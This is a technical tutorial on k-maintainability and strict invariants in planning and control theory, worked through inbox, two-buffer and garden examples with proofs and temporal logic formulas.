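# Keeping a condition true when outside events can break it: k-maintainability and strict invariants

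## Outside events and the demand that a condition always hold

In planning and control theory, a maintenance goal is a condition that an agent has to keep true over time, whereas an ordinary goal is one it has to bring about once. For example, a customer service department might tell an agent to keep its inbox empty. The agent answers and removes messages whenever it can, but customers continue to write, so the inbox will hold something much of the time however hard the agent works. In a busy week it may never be empty. Whether the agent is doing its job therefore depends on what "keep" means.

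The example comes from *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008), which proposed a definition called k-maintainability for goals of this kind. Roughly, an agent k-maintains a condition if it can always restore the condition within k steps, provided that outside events pause for that long. Three of the four authors, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, had published an earlier version of the idea in *Maintainability* (2000), where they contrasted it with an older notion from control theory that they found too strict. Explaining their objection requires a model in which the agent is not the only source of change.

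### A world with two sources of change

The model comes from the study of discrete event systems, the branch of control theory that deals with factories, networks and programs whose state changes in separate jumps. A system has four parts, written (S, A, Φ, poss):

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions. Some belong to the agent. The rest are exogenous actions, changes of state that come from the environment and that the agent can neither choose nor refuse.
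- Φ(s, a) is the set of states that may result when action a happens in state s. If the set has more than one member, the outcome is uncertain.
- poss(s) is the set of actions that can happen in state s. Every possible action leads to at least one state.

The exogenous actions that can happen in s form a subset of poss(s), written exo(s). The modeller chooses exo(s), so any guarantee covers only the disturbances the modeller thought to include.

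For a small inbox, let the state be the number of messages waiting, from 0 up to a capacity N of at least 2. The agent can process a message, which lowers the count by one, or wait, which leaves the count unchanged. The one exogenous action is an arrival, which raises the count by one unless the inbox is full, in which case the message bounces and the count stays at N. The condition f is "the inbox is empty", so the goal set E, the set of states where f is true, contains only 0.

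A trajectory is one possible history of the system, an endless alternation of states and actions s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, in which each action is possible in the state before it and each new state is one of that action's possible results. The agent and the environment can act in any order, so ten arrivals may come between two steps of the agent, or none. Baral and colleagues allow this because the real world has no arbiter to make the two take turns.

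Much of the planning literature does assume such an arbiter. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), for instance, treats planning as a two-player game in which the agent makes a move and the environment replies. This assumption can change the outcome. Suppose the inbox starts empty and the agent processes a message whenever there is one. With strict turns, the count alternates between 0 and 1, so the inbox is empty every other step. Without them, two messages may arrive before the agent's first step. One arrival per step is then enough to keep the count alternating between 1 and 2, so the inbox never empties.

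The same issue arises in testing AI agents built on large language models. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe that in most benchmarks for such agents, the environment changes only when the agent acts. In their benchmark, the simulated clock keeps running while the model reasons, and outside events can happen in the meantime. In an experiment in *Engagement Process* (2026), similar to the inbox example, emails with deadlines arrive at random while an assistant works on a long main task.

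The model simplifies time by allowing only one action at any instant. Baral and colleagues assume that the time points are fine enough to put any two actions in some order, which avoids the difficulty of simultaneous events. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that an action and an outside event that happen at exactly the same time can produce a result that no sequence of the two would produce. For example, water that would otherwise spill may stay where it is.

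A policy, or control, is a rule K that assigns an agent action K(s) to a state s. The action depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. K may be undefined in some states, where the agent does nothing. When the agent follows K, the only actions that can happen in s are K(s) and the environment's actions exo(s), which the policy cannot restrict.

The closure is the set of states that the system can reach from its start states under the policy, with the policy's actions and exogenous actions in any order. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains the start states and, for each state s in the set, every state in Φ(s, a) whenever a is K(s) or a member of exo(s). A good policy can make the closure smaller. In a six-state example from Baral and colleagues, the agent starts in one of two states, and in one of them it can choose between two actions. It can reach all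 six states if it may take either action, but only four if it always takes the first. In the inbox, no policy makes the closure smaller, since arrivals alone can raise the count from 0 to N.

### Always, and always eventually

Temporal logic is a notation for claims about how a system changes over time. Two of its operators can express what "keep f true" might mean. The formula □f, read "always f", is true at a point of a trajectory if f holds at that point and at every later one. ◇f, read "eventually f", is true at a point if f holds at that point or a later one. A policy satisfies a formula if every trajectory that can occur under the policy satisfies it.

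The obvious translation of "keep f true" is □f, a strict invariant that requires every state in the closure to lie in E. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe the standard way to prove such a property, which is to check that the condition holds at the start and that each individual action preserves it. The inbox passes the first check but fails the second, because an arrival turns 0 into 1. No policy can prevent this, since the arrival is not the agent's action. Once f has been false for a single step, □f is false of that trajectory whatever happens next, so it is false whether the agent clears the message at once or leaves it for a year.

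Planning researchers nonetheless use this reading. Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, write G q, another notation for □q, and gloss it as "maintain q". Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2021), in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, object that "always in the future" cannot express a promise to keep a lawn green, because maintaining a condition includes re-establishing it after it has become false. Baral and colleagues likewise take the word "maintain" to mean putting things back after they go out of shape.

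That suggests the weaker formula □◇f. It requires that from every point on, f eventually holds again, so over an endless history f holds infinitely often. Manna and Pnueli class such requirements as recurrence properties. An inbox that fills and empties every day satisfies □◇f but violates □f.

Control theorists had already worked out a version of this requirement for discrete event systems. *Stability and stabilizability of discrete event dynamic systems* (Özveren, Willsky and Antsaklis, 1991) is the source, and *Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems* (Özveren and Willsky, 1989) restates the definitions. A state is stable with respect to a set of states E if every trajectory from it visits E infinitely often. A set of start states is stabilizable if some policy makes all of them stable and never leads to a state in which nothing further can happen. In the original setting,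 the controller controls the system by switching events off, and the events it cannot switch off correspond to exogenous actions.

Özveren and Willsky remark that stability in this sense is closer to resilience or error recovery than to the word's usual meaning. The system may leave E any number of times, as long as it always returns, however the environment behaves. In a finite system, this requirement also limits how long a return can take. If the system stays outside E for more steps than there are states, some state must occur twice, so the system can go round a loop outside E, and nothing in the model prevents it from doing so forever. Stability therefore means that no loop avoids E, and a stable system with n states returns to E within n transitions, including the environment's.

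The inbox is not stabilizable because it has such a loop under every policy. When the inbox is full, each new message bounces and leaves it full, and another message can always arrive before the agent's next step.

Nakamura and colleagues give an example in which the environment does no damage. Their system has five states, two of them in E. From one of the other three, a single agent action leads into E, but an exogenous action that leaves the state unchanged can also occur there. Because this exogenous action may repeat forever before the agent gets to act, the system is not stabilizable, even though the agent is never more than three of its own actions from E.

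### The agent that tries and the agent that does not

Baral and colleagues object that these verdicts treat good and bad agents alike. Suppose one agent in charge of the inbox processes a message whenever there is one, and another always waits. Under either policy, messages may keep arriving forever, in which case the inbox fills up and stays full. Both agents therefore fail □◇f, and both fail □f at the first arrival, even though the department would want to keep the first agent and replace the second.

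This is because the formulas describe a sequence of states but not who caused each change. A count that stays high because customers keep writing therefore looks the same as one that stays high because nobody is reading the mail. Baral and colleagues note that temporal logic can express the difference once it has a way to distinguish the agent's changes from the environment's.

The same problem arises with databases and robots as with inboxes. A database may require every department's manager to be on the list of employees. If a user deletes a manager, the rule breaks, and triggers (small programs that run automatically after an update) delete the department and its remaining staff records to restore it. Under an unbroken stream of updates the database may never become consistent, but it would be odd to call the triggers faulty. Similarly, a robot may be told to keep the space in front of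 it clear. Someone who puts a new obstacle there each time the robot turns away can defeat any policy, but the robot's designers may still be content if the space becomes clear whenever nobody interferes.

A sceptic could answer that endless interference is so unlikely that it should be ignored. One established way to do so is to give each outside event a probability, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* does. If there is always some fixed chance that the agent acts before the next message arrives, the diligent agent will empty the inbox again and again with probability 1, while the agent that only waits will not. Another established way is to use a strong cyclic plan, which Pistore and Vardi describe for actions that may fail. Under this approach, a robot that keeps trying to pick up an object counts as successful if the only way it could fail for ever is for every attempt to fail.

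Either remedy separates the two agents, so the complaint applies to requiring □f or □◇f over all histories, but not to other ways of judging a policy. However, neither remedy by itself limits how long the repair may take. Both also treat a long run of interference as bad luck, which is a poor description of an opponent deliberately working against the robot, or of the denial-of-service attack to which Baral and colleagues compare a relentless flood of updates.

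### A pause in which to repair

Their own remedy makes no assumption about how often the environment interferes. They instead consider what the agent would accomplish during a window of non-interference, which is a run of consecutive steps in which no exogenous action occurs. The diligent agent needs a window of at most N steps to empty the inbox, whatever state the flood has left it in, while the agent that waits would not empty it in a window of any length.

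Nakamura and colleagues describe the change from a strict invariant to k-maintainability as replacing a hard constraint with a softer one. If there is never a window free of outside events, the agent is not required to restore the condition. If an outside event cuts a window short, the agent starts again from the resulting state, and the next window has to be long enough for it to restore the condition from there.

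In some systems the designer can also create the window by holding back outside events. Nakamura and colleagues point out that database systems in practice block outside updates until the triggers have finished. More generally, if repair never takes more than k steps and no step takes longer than t units of time, a gatekeeper that admits one outside request per k × t units leaves enough time for every repair. Conversely, the designers of a service that must accept m requests per unit of time can work out how small k has to be, then look for a policy that repairs the damage within k steps.

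## The definition of k-maintainability, worked on two buffers

Baral and colleagues make the informal idea of k-maintainability exact by specifying which states the guarantee covers, what the agent does from each of them when no outside events interfere, and when that behavior counts as success.

### Closure, unfolding and goal

The guarantee has to cover every state in the closure, not just the start states, because outside events may move the system out of the start states before the agent takes its first step. It doesn't cover states outside the closure, because a policy would then fail because of states the system never reaches under that policy.

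From each state s in the closure, one follows the policy for up to k steps with no exogenous actions. For a system A and a policy K, Unfoldₖ(s, A, K) is the set of all state sequences s₀, s₁, …, sₗ that meet these conditions:

- The sequence starts at s and has at most k steps, so s₀ = s and l ≤ k.
- Every step is the policy's own. For each j < l, K(sⱼ) is defined and the next state is a member of Φ(sⱼ, K(sⱼ)).
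- If the sequence has fewer than k steps, K is undefined in its last state.

The last condition lets a sequence stop early only where the agent has no further action. Without it, the set would always include the sequence containing only s, so no policy could pass the test that follows unless s was already in E.

The policy K **k-maintains** a set of start states S with respect to E if, for every s in the closure, every sequence in Unfoldₖ(s, A, K) contains a state in E. The set S is k-maintainable if some policy k-maintains it, and maintainable if it is k-maintainable for some k. When k = 0, each sequence contains only s, so every state in the closure must be in E, which is a strict invariant.

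A policy that needs at most k steps also meets the requirement for any larger number, so the smallest k that works is the one of interest. If a set is maintainable, this k is no larger than the number of states outside E because, as with stability, a longer run outside E would contain a loop.

The six-state system from the previous section shows why the closure matters. The agent starts in state b, and E contains only h. Action a leads from b to c, from c to d and from d to h. The agent can also take a shorter route, using action a′ to get from b to f and then action a to get from f to h. But in f, an outside event can move the system to g, where nothing further can happen.

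If the agent always takes a, the closure is {b, c, d, h}. With k = 3, the unfoldings are ⟨b, c, d, h⟩, ⟨c, d, h⟩, ⟨d, h⟩ and ⟨h⟩. All of them contain h, so the policy 3-maintains the goal. The shortcut needs only two steps if nothing interferes, but it brings f, and therefore g, into the closure. The agent can never reach h from g, so a policy that takes the shortcut fails for every k.

Baral and colleagues then add an outside event that can move the system from c to f. The closure now includes the dead end g whichever action the agent chooses in b, so no policy maintains the goal for any k. If the agent also gains an action in g that leads to either f or h, the goal becomes 3-maintainable again, because the agent needs at most two steps to reach the goal from g and three from b.

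When an action has several possible outcomes, all of them have to lead to E in time. In another variant of the system, action a in state b may lead to either c or g. Unfold₃ from b then contains ⟨b, c, d, h⟩ and ⟨b, g⟩. The second sequence never reaches h, so the policy fails, however unlikely that outcome is.

The same goes for an action that usually works but can leave the state unchanged. If the inbox agent's attempts to process a message could fail in this way, some unfolding would contain only failed attempts, so no k would be large enough. The definition therefore allows for endless outside interference but not for endless failure of the agent's own actions. A modeller who wants to allow for both can represent the failure as an exogenous action, so that a window without outside events also has no failures.

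The formal definition of k-maintainability is slightly weaker than the way people usually explain it. Baral and Eiter's *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* describes an agent that has to keep a room clean and promises that, if nobody interferes for k steps, the room will be clean after that. The definition only requires the room to be clean at some point during those steps, so an agent that repeatedly cleaned the room and made it dirty again would satisfy it.

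To close the gap, the designer can leave the policy undefined in E, so that the agent stops as soon as the condition holds. The guarantee still holds because the agent behaves as before until it reaches E, and removing actions cannot enlarge the closure.

### Interruptions in the middle of a repair

The definition needs no separate clause for an outside event that interrupts a repair. The event leaves the system in a state that is also in the closure, so the definition already guarantees that the agent again needs at most k undisturbed steps from there.

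Under its policy, the agent's action depends only on the current state. The agent has to know which state it is in, but not whether its own actions or an outside event brought it there. It therefore does not have to notice the interruption.

After an interruption, the count starts again from zero. In an inbox with room for ten messages, k is 10. Suppose the agent has cut a full inbox to three messages when another one arrives. Four more undisturbed steps would empty it, but the definition only guarantees an empty inbox within ten, because the same k applies to the whole closure. In other systems, one event may undo all the work. If such an event occurs after every k − 1 steps, the agent may never finish, so k-maintainability does not limit the total length of a repair that events keep interrupting.

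This simple treatment works because the policy chooses one action at a time. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States* extends maintainability to policies that produce sequences of actions. We must then distinguish an agent that completes its sequence undisturbed from one that the environment stops partway.

### The two-buffer system

Baral and colleagues' main example has two buffers, or temporary stores. Objects arrive in buffer 1, and the agent moves them to buffer 2 and processes them there, after which they disappear. An agent that keeps an upload folder clear by moving submitted files to other directories has a similar job. Bjäreland (2001) had already used the two-buffer example in *Model-Based Execution Monitoring*.

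Each buffer holds up to three objects. A state (i, j) means that there are i objects in buffer 1 and j in buffer 2, so there are sixteen states. Four actions can change them:

| Action | Who | Effect on (i, j) | Possible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| M12: move an object to buffer 2 | agent | (i − 1, j + 1) | i ≥ 1 and j ≤ 2 |
| M21: move an object back to buffer 1 | agent | (i + 1, j − 1) | i ≤ 2 and j ≥ 1 |
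| Proc: process an object | agent | (i, j − 1) | j ≥ 1 |
| Ins: an object arrives | environment | (i + 1, j) | i ≤ 2 |

The published version uses arithmetic modulo 3 here, which must be a mistake, since a count modulo 3 can never be 3. Ordinary arithmetic is enough, because the conditions in the last column already keep both counts between 0 and 3.

The goal is to keep buffer 1 empty, so E consists of the states (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Both buffers start empty. Baral and colleagues consider a policy under which the agent moves an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2 whenever buffer 1 has one and buffer 2 has room. Otherwise, the agent processes an object from buffer 2 if there is one. In (0, 0), the agent does nothing.

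This is a sensible policy, but the environment can defeat it. Two objects arrive before the agent's first step, and another arrives after each of its first two moves. The system is then in (2, 2). The agent moves an object, which leads to (1, 3), and processes one, which leads to (1, 2). From there the system can repeat the following cycle forever:

(1, 2) → Ins → (2, 2) → M12 → (1, 3) → Proc → (1, 2)

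Buffer 1 is never empty again, even though the agent acts twice for every arrival. Each object takes two actions, one to move it and one to process it, so the agent can handle objects only as fast as they arrive and never clears the backlog. In state (1, 2), one more move would empty buffer 1, but a new object always arrives before the agent can make that move.

No other policy does better, so the goal is not stabilizable. Suppose an object arrives whenever buffer 1 has room. The agent can then act only when buffer 1 is full, and no single action removes more than one object from it, so once buffer 1 fills, it always holds two or three objects. If the policy is undefined when buffer 1 is full, nothing further can happen there, which stabilizability also rules out.

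The looser goal of having at most two objects in buffer 1 is stabilizable. This goal fails only when buffer 1 is full, and no object can arrive then, so the agent is sure to get a chance to act. The agent needs at most two actions, Proc to make room in buffer 2 and M12 to move an object there from buffer 1.

This result depends on how the modeller treats arrivals at a full buffer. If they could occur but left the state unchanged, as in the inbox, an endless series of them could keep buffer 1 full, and the looser goal would not be stabilizable. It would still be 2-maintainable, because such events add no states to the closure. Bjäreland considers a variant in which an arrival at a full buffer puts the system into a failure state, and points out that stabilizability is then lost. Maintainability is also lost if the agent cannot leave the failure state, since four quick arrivals lead there from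 (0, 0) under any policy.

An agent left alone can reach the original goal, an empty buffer 1, from any state. The worst case is (3, 3), where buffer 2 starts full. Baral and colleagues describe an agent that processes three objects to reach (3, 0), then moves three to reach (0, 3). Their policy instead alternates between Proc and M12, and also takes six steps. The table below gives the fewest undisturbed agent actions needed to empty buffer 1 from each state.

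| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **i = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **i = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **i = 2** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **i = 3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If buffer 1 holds i objects and buffer 2 holds j, the agent needs i moves. If i + j is more than three, it also has to process i + j − 3 objects, because buffer 2 can hold only three. No state needs more than six actions, so the goal is 6-maintainable.

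### Why no policy can promise fewer than six steps

Six steps are necessary from (3, 3), but this does not yet prove that 6 is the smallest possible k for a system that starts empty, because a different policy might keep the system from ever reaching (3, 3).

For example, an agent might always process an object in buffer 2 before moving another one there. If the system starts empty, buffer 2 then never holds more than one object, so the closure has eight states instead of sixteen. According to the table, the state farthest from the goal, (3, 1), is only four steps away.

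But the agent cannot take that four-step route without abandoning its policy, because the route uses the spare room in buffer 2. Under that policy, it must alternate between processing and moving objects (Proc, M12, Proc, M12, Proc, M12), which again takes six steps. If it changes the policy to use the spare room, the closure grows to include states with more objects in buffer 2.

A similar argument applies to every policy. For any policy that maintains the goal from (0, 0), let c be the largest number of objects that buffer 2 holds in any state of the policy's closure.

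1. The state (3, c) is in the closure, because arrivals alone can fill buffer 1 while buffer 2 holds c objects.
2. Suppose the agent now empties buffer 1 undisturbed. Every state it passes through is also in the closure, so buffer 2 never holds more than c objects.
3. Three objects have to leave buffer 1, and M12 removes only one at a time, so the agent makes at least three moves. Moving objects back with M21 would only add to this number.
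4. Buffer 2 gains three objects overall and must not end up with more than the c it started with, so the agent also processes at least three.

The agent therefore needs at least six steps from (3, c), whatever c is. Six steps are also enough, so 6 is the smallest k.

The choice of policy does matter if the goal is to empty both buffers, so that E contains only (0, 0). From (3, c) the agent must then make three moves and process 3 + c objects, which takes 6 + c steps. The smallest possible c is 1, because the agent can process objects only in buffer 2 and has to put at least one there. The agent that handles one object at a time achieves c = 1, so the smallest k for a system that starts empty is 7.

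If the system may start in any state, (3, 3) is in the closure from the beginning. Three moves and six processings then take 9 steps, the figure Baral and colleagues give. Their policy also needs 9 steps when the system starts empty, because it lets buffer 2 fill up.

The same count works for buffers of any capacity n. If both buffers start empty, the smallest k is 2n for emptying buffer 1 and 2n + 1 for emptying both. If the system may start in any state, emptying both takes 3n steps.

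### Changing the start states or the goal

Baral and colleagues observe that a policy that k-maintains E from the start states S also k-maintains E from any other set of start states inside the original closure, because the new start states lead only to states that the guarantee already covers. They also observe that the policy k-maintains any larger goal set that includes E, because a sequence that contains a state in E also contains a state in the larger set.

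The guarantee is restricted to the original closure, so it may not hold from states outside it. Under Baral and colleagues' policy, the two-buffer system can reach all sixteen states from (0, 0), so its six-step guarantee for buffer 1 holds from any start. The agent that handles one object at a time has the same guarantee when the system starts empty, but its closure does not include (3, 3). If it started there, it would process all three objects in buffer 2 before its first move and take eight steps to empty buffer 1.

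A smaller goal set may need a larger k or be impossible to maintain. For example, no policy maintains the goal of buffer 1 empty and buffer 2 full, which is the state (0, 3). In (0, 0) the agent has no objects to work with and cannot add any, so it cannot reach (0, 3) by itself.

### Why stabilizability does not imply maintainability

Stability and k-maintainability both require the system to get from every reachable state to E within a fixed number of steps, which is how Ozveren and Willsky word their definition of stability. Stability requires this of every run that the agent and the environment can produce together, while k-maintainability requires it only of the runs that the agent produces alone.

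The five-state system of Nakamura and colleagues, which a single harmless event prevents from being stabilizable, is nevertheless maintainable. Its states are s₁ to s₅, and E contains s₄ and s₅. The agent has exactly one action in each state:

- From s₁, it leads to s₂.
- From s₂ and from s₃, it leads to s₄.
- From s₄ it leads to s₅, and from s₅ back to s₄.

Two outside events can happen, both only in s₂. One moves the system to s₃, and the other leaves it in s₂. The agent needs two steps from s₁ and one from either s₂ or s₃, so the system is 2-maintainable. Nakamura and colleagues give a looser limit of three steps.

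Without the event that changes nothing, the system would also be stabilizable, because every trajectory would reach E within three transitions, even if the other event moved the system to s₃.

Nakamura and colleagues stated as a proposition that every stabilizable set of states is maintainable, but their proof has a gap. They took stabilizability to be the stronger property because it requires more runs to succeed. Their proof starts from a trajectory that leads from a given state to E. Such a trajectory must exist if the state is stable. The proof then treats every step of the trajectory as the policy's own, although some steps may be outside events, which the agent cannot bring about.

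A two-state system refutes the proposition. A garden is either dry or watered, and the gardener has no hose. When the garden is dry, the only thing that can happen is rain, which waters it. Once watered, it stays watered, and the gardener waits. Let E contain only the watered state.

The dry state is stabilizable because a trajectory is an endless series of actions, and the only action possible in the dry state is rain, after which the garden stays watered. But the dry state is not maintainable. The gardener has no action there, so for every k the only unfolding is the sequence ⟨dry⟩, which contains no state in E.

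The two-buffer system behaves in the same way if the goal is to have something in buffer 1. Suppose the agent does nothing until buffer 1 is full, then moves an object to buffer 2 if there is room and otherwise processes one. From (0, 0), only an arrival can happen, and after the first arrival buffer 1 is never empty again. So the goal is stabilizable, but it is not maintainable, because in (0, 0) the agent can only wait for an object to arrive.

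The proposition of 2000 does hold for policies that have an action in every closure state outside E. Under such a policy, an undisturbed run can always continue until it reaches E. A run that never reached E would be an endless trajectory outside E, which stability rules out. Because the system is finite, there is also a limit on how long the run can take to reach E. The gardener's policy does not qualify because it has no action in the dry state.

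Baral and colleagues point out that agents often have actions with the same effects as the outside events, and that when they do, every stabilizable system is also maintainable. For example, a gardener with a hose can produce the same effects as rain.

Bjäreland, who co-wrote the original paper, corrected the error before the 2008 article did. He wrote in 2001 that neither property implies the other. Baral and colleagues explained in a 2004 technical report that this is because every path from the start states to E may involve an exogenous action. The proposition of 2000 would be true under Bjäreland's own definition, which requires a policy to assign a possible action to every state. He presumably did not mean this requirement literally, because the agent in his buffer example has no possible action in (0, 0).

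Removing an outside event from the model can never harm a k-maintaining policy, because the closure can only get smaller and the undisturbed runs, in which the policy restores the condition without the environment's help, remain the same. But it can destroy stabilizability, because a stabilizing policy may rely on the environment to help restore the condition. If rain becomes impossible, for example, nothing can happen in the dry garden, and it never becomes watered.

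## The same requirement in temporal logic and as an invariant with a counter

As the inbox example showed, □f and □◇f treat a diligent agent and an idle one alike. No other formula about the states alone can express k-maintainability either. Suppose that two rooms, A and B, start clean, and that a visitor can make either of them dirty. The goal is a clean room. Once a room is dirty, one of two things can happen next:

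| | The room becomes clean | The room stays dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | the agent cleans it | a visitor walks through again |
| Room B | a visitor cleans it | the agent waits |

In both rooms, a clean state is always followed by a dirty one, and a dirty state by either. The possible sequences of states are the same, so any formula about cleanliness alone is true of both rooms or of neither. But the agent in room A 1-maintains the goal, while the agent in room B does not k-maintain it for any k. Logics that also describe the alternatives open at each point cannot distinguish the rooms either, because both rooms have the same states and the same moves between them.

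### Recording interference in the state

Baral and colleagues solve this by adding a proposition, *interfered*, which is true if an exogenous action has just produced the current state and false if the agent's action did. Both kinds of action may lead to the same state, in which case the model needs two copies of it.

Their formula also uses the operator ○ ("next"), where ○φ is true at a point if φ holds at the following one. Step[k](φ) abbreviates φ ∨ ○φ ∨ ○○φ ∨ …, up to k nested operators, and means that φ holds now or within k steps. If φE is true exactly in the states of E, the requirement on every trajectory from the start states is:

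□ Step[k](interfered ∨ φE)

The formula is meant to translate a statement about trajectories: whenever the next k actions are all the agent's, the current state or one of the next k states is in E. As printed, it is slightly too lenient. The next k actions produce the next k states, so only those states can show whether an event has interrupted the agent. Step[k] also checks the current state, where *interfered* may be true because of an event before the k steps began.

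A system with three states, g, x and y, shows the effect. It starts in g, which is the only state in E. The only outside event moves it from g to x. The agent then moves it from x to y and from y back to g, where it does nothing. For k = 1, the formula holds at x because *interfered* is true there, and at y because the next state is g. The formula therefore holds for k = 1. But Unfold₁(x) contains only ⟨x, y⟩, which does not reach E, so the policy 2-maintains the goal but does not 1-maintain it.

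The error is never more than one step, as long as the agent always has an action outside E. The agent's first action after a disturbance leads to a state where *interfered* is false, and from there the formula allows k more steps. In the two-buffer system where buffer 1 must be kept empty, the formula gives 5 instead of 6, because only an arrival can produce a state six steps from the goal. For k = 0, the formula even holds in room A, which is not always clean.

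To correct the formula, one can let only interference in the next k steps excuse the agent:

□ (φE ∨ ○(interfered ∨ φE) ∨ ○○(interfered ∨ φE) ∨ …), again up to k nested operators

At x this now fails for k = 1 and holds for k = 2. For k = 0, only the strict invariant □φE is left.

Nakamura and colleagues had used a different approach in 2000, with temporal operators that refer directly to whether the agent or the environment caused each transition. Their version checks for interference in the right place, but it checks for the goal only in the k states after the current one. An agent that leaves E for one step and then returns would fail their test for k = 1, although it 1-maintains E.

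### Agents with no action to take

Even the corrected formula accepts some agents that the definition rejects. A trajectory never ends, so if the policy is undefined in a state where an outside event is possible, an event must come next, and the formula doesn't require the agent to reach E when an event interferes. For example, an inbox agent with no action in any state satisfies the formula for every k ≥ 1, because every state after the start comes from an arrival. An agent that explicitly waits would fail, because it can keep waiting outside E without interference.

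Baral and colleagues say they simplify the formula by ignoring trajectories that stop. But the proposition they derive it from has the same problem. It adds an idle step only in states where nothing else can happen, and that step then counts as a missed opportunity for the agent. In the dry garden from the previous section, rain can happen, so there is no idle step, and the proposition's condition holds for k = 1 even though the goal is not maintainable.

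The fix is to require separately that the policy has an action in every closure state outside E. The corrected formula agrees with the definition because any k consecutive agent steps on a trajectory form one of the sequences in Unfoldₖ, and a shorter sequence can end only in a state where the policy is undefined, and that state must now be in E.

### Counting steps since the last disturbance

The same requirement can take the form of a strict invariant if the state includes a counter. Let c be the number of consecutive steps that the agent has taken outside E since the last disturbance. It starts at 0 and changes as follows:

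- An exogenous action sets c to 0.
- An agent action that starts and ends outside E adds 1 to c.
- Any other agent action sets c to 0.

A policy K k-maintains E if and only if, for every reachable pair (s, c), either s is in E, or K(s) is defined and c is less than k.

To see why, suppose that a reachable pair violates the condition. If s is outside E and K(s) is undefined, the unfolding from s stops at once without reaching E. If c has reached k, the agent has just taken k undisturbed steps without reaching E. In both cases, the policy fails the definition. Conversely, if the policy fails the definition, some unfolding avoids E. It either stops early in a state without an action or runs for k steps, which brings c to at least k. For k = 0, c is never less than k, so every reachable state must be in E.

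In an inbox with room for two messages, an agent that processes a message whenever it can reaches only four pairs of message count and c: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Since c never exceeds 1, the agent 2-maintains an empty inbox. Constant arrivals can hold the system at (2, 0) forever without violating the invariant, because each arrival resets c to 0. If the agent waits, c grows by one with each wait until it reaches k, however large k is.

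A similar count is implicit in the temporal formula. Some planning algorithms that build policies from general temporal formulas rewrite the formula after each state into what the rest of the trajectory must satisfy. Baral and colleagues show that, for their formula, the pending obligation is Step[k − 1] after one state in which neither *interfered* nor φE is true, Step[k − 2] after two such states, and so on.

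The agent does not need the counter. Suppose a policy that may depend on c satisfies the invariant. We can then define a new policy that depends only on the state. In each reachable state outside E, it takes the action that the original policy chooses at the highest value of c with which the original reaches that state. Each undisturbed step that stays outside E then leads to a state whose highest value is greater by at least one. Since these values stay below k, the agent must reach E within k steps. The new policy reaches only states that the original policy can reach.

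The counter adds a definite point of failure. A finite record of the states, the actions and who caused them can show that an agent has broken a k-step guarantee, but no finite record can show that it has broken □◇f, because f might still become true later.

It also lets us express the goal as a reward function, the usual way to specify goals in planning under uncertainty. In 2008, Baral and colleagues remarked that nobody knew how to do this for k-maintenance. A reward that depends only on the states of the original system cannot express the goal in general, because it would give rooms A and B the same value whenever their moves had the same probabilities.

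With the counter, one can instead assign a penalty the first time the system enters a pair that violates the invariant. If every possible event and outcome has positive probability, the expected penalty is zero exactly when no such pair is reachable. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses this kind of value function for policies that must avoid failure states, and the value is 0 exactly when the policy is safe.

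### When a strict invariant is achievable

For k = 0, the agent's actions don't affect whether a successful policy exists. Exogenous actions can occur in any order before the agent's first step, so every policy's closure includes all the states that exogenous actions alone can reach from the start states. If any of those states lies outside E, every policy fails. If they all lie in E, a policy that is undefined everywhere succeeds, because its closure contains only those states.

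In this model, a strict invariant is achievable exactly when exogenous actions alone cannot lead out of E from the start states. Baral and colleagues observe that 0-maintainability therefore leaves the agent with nothing to do. The agent can still break the invariant, but its actions cannot make an unachievable invariant achievable.

The two-buffer system has examples of both kinds. If the system starts at (0, 0), an agent that does nothing keeps buffer 2 empty forever, because objects arrive only in buffer 1. An agent that moves an object to buffer 2 breaks this invariant. No agent can always keep buffer 1 empty, because an object may arrive before the agent has acted.

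Pistore and Vardi find a related contrast in a game where a hostile and a friendly player take turns choosing the outcomes of actions. In one of their examples, every choice is between a state labelled p and a state labelled q. The friendly player can avoid q forever only if the hostile player never moves, but can ensure that p is visited infinitely often just by moving infinitely often.

### Models in which the agent can act first

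This result assumes that any possible event may occur before the agent's next action. In a turn-based game, the agent always gets a move between any two moves of the environment. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) defines a turn-based game in which one player tries to avoid a set of bad states. That player's strategy wins if no bad state is reachable after deleting the player's moves that the strategy does not choose.

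*Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) describes how to find the states from which the agent can win such a game. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and keeps only those where the agent has a safe move that leads back into the set whatever the reply. It repeats this until the set stops changing. The agent can keep the invariant if all the start states remain in the set.

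With strict turns, for example, the diligent inbox agent can keep the invariant that at most one message is waiting, but an agent that always waits breaks it when the second message arrives. Strict turns do not help if the inbox must always be empty, because the customer can break that invariant in a single move.

Supervisory control theory studies how a controller can restrict the events of a discrete system. It starts from a condition close to the one for k = 0. In the standard theory, the controller can switch off some events but not others. After any permitted history, every event that the controller cannot switch off must lead to another permitted history, a requirement that Reniers and Cai (2024) restate in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*. The system must also always be able to go on to complete a task, so the controller cannot simply switch off every event it can.

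Reniers and Cai then add forcible events, which the controller can make happen before any other event. For instance, a pedestrian may hurry across the road in front of a slowly approaching car. A dangerous event is acceptable if the controller can force a permitted event in its place. They prove that a controller can enforce a specification without blocking the system if and only if every permitted history meets either the standard condition or this new one.

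The modeller has to choose the forcible events carefully. If waiting were forcible in the inbox example, the agent could keep the inbox empty by waiting forever, since each wait would pre-empt the next arrival. Some timed models avoid this by letting a forced event pre-empt only the next clock tick. Other events can still happen first, so forcing protects less against them.

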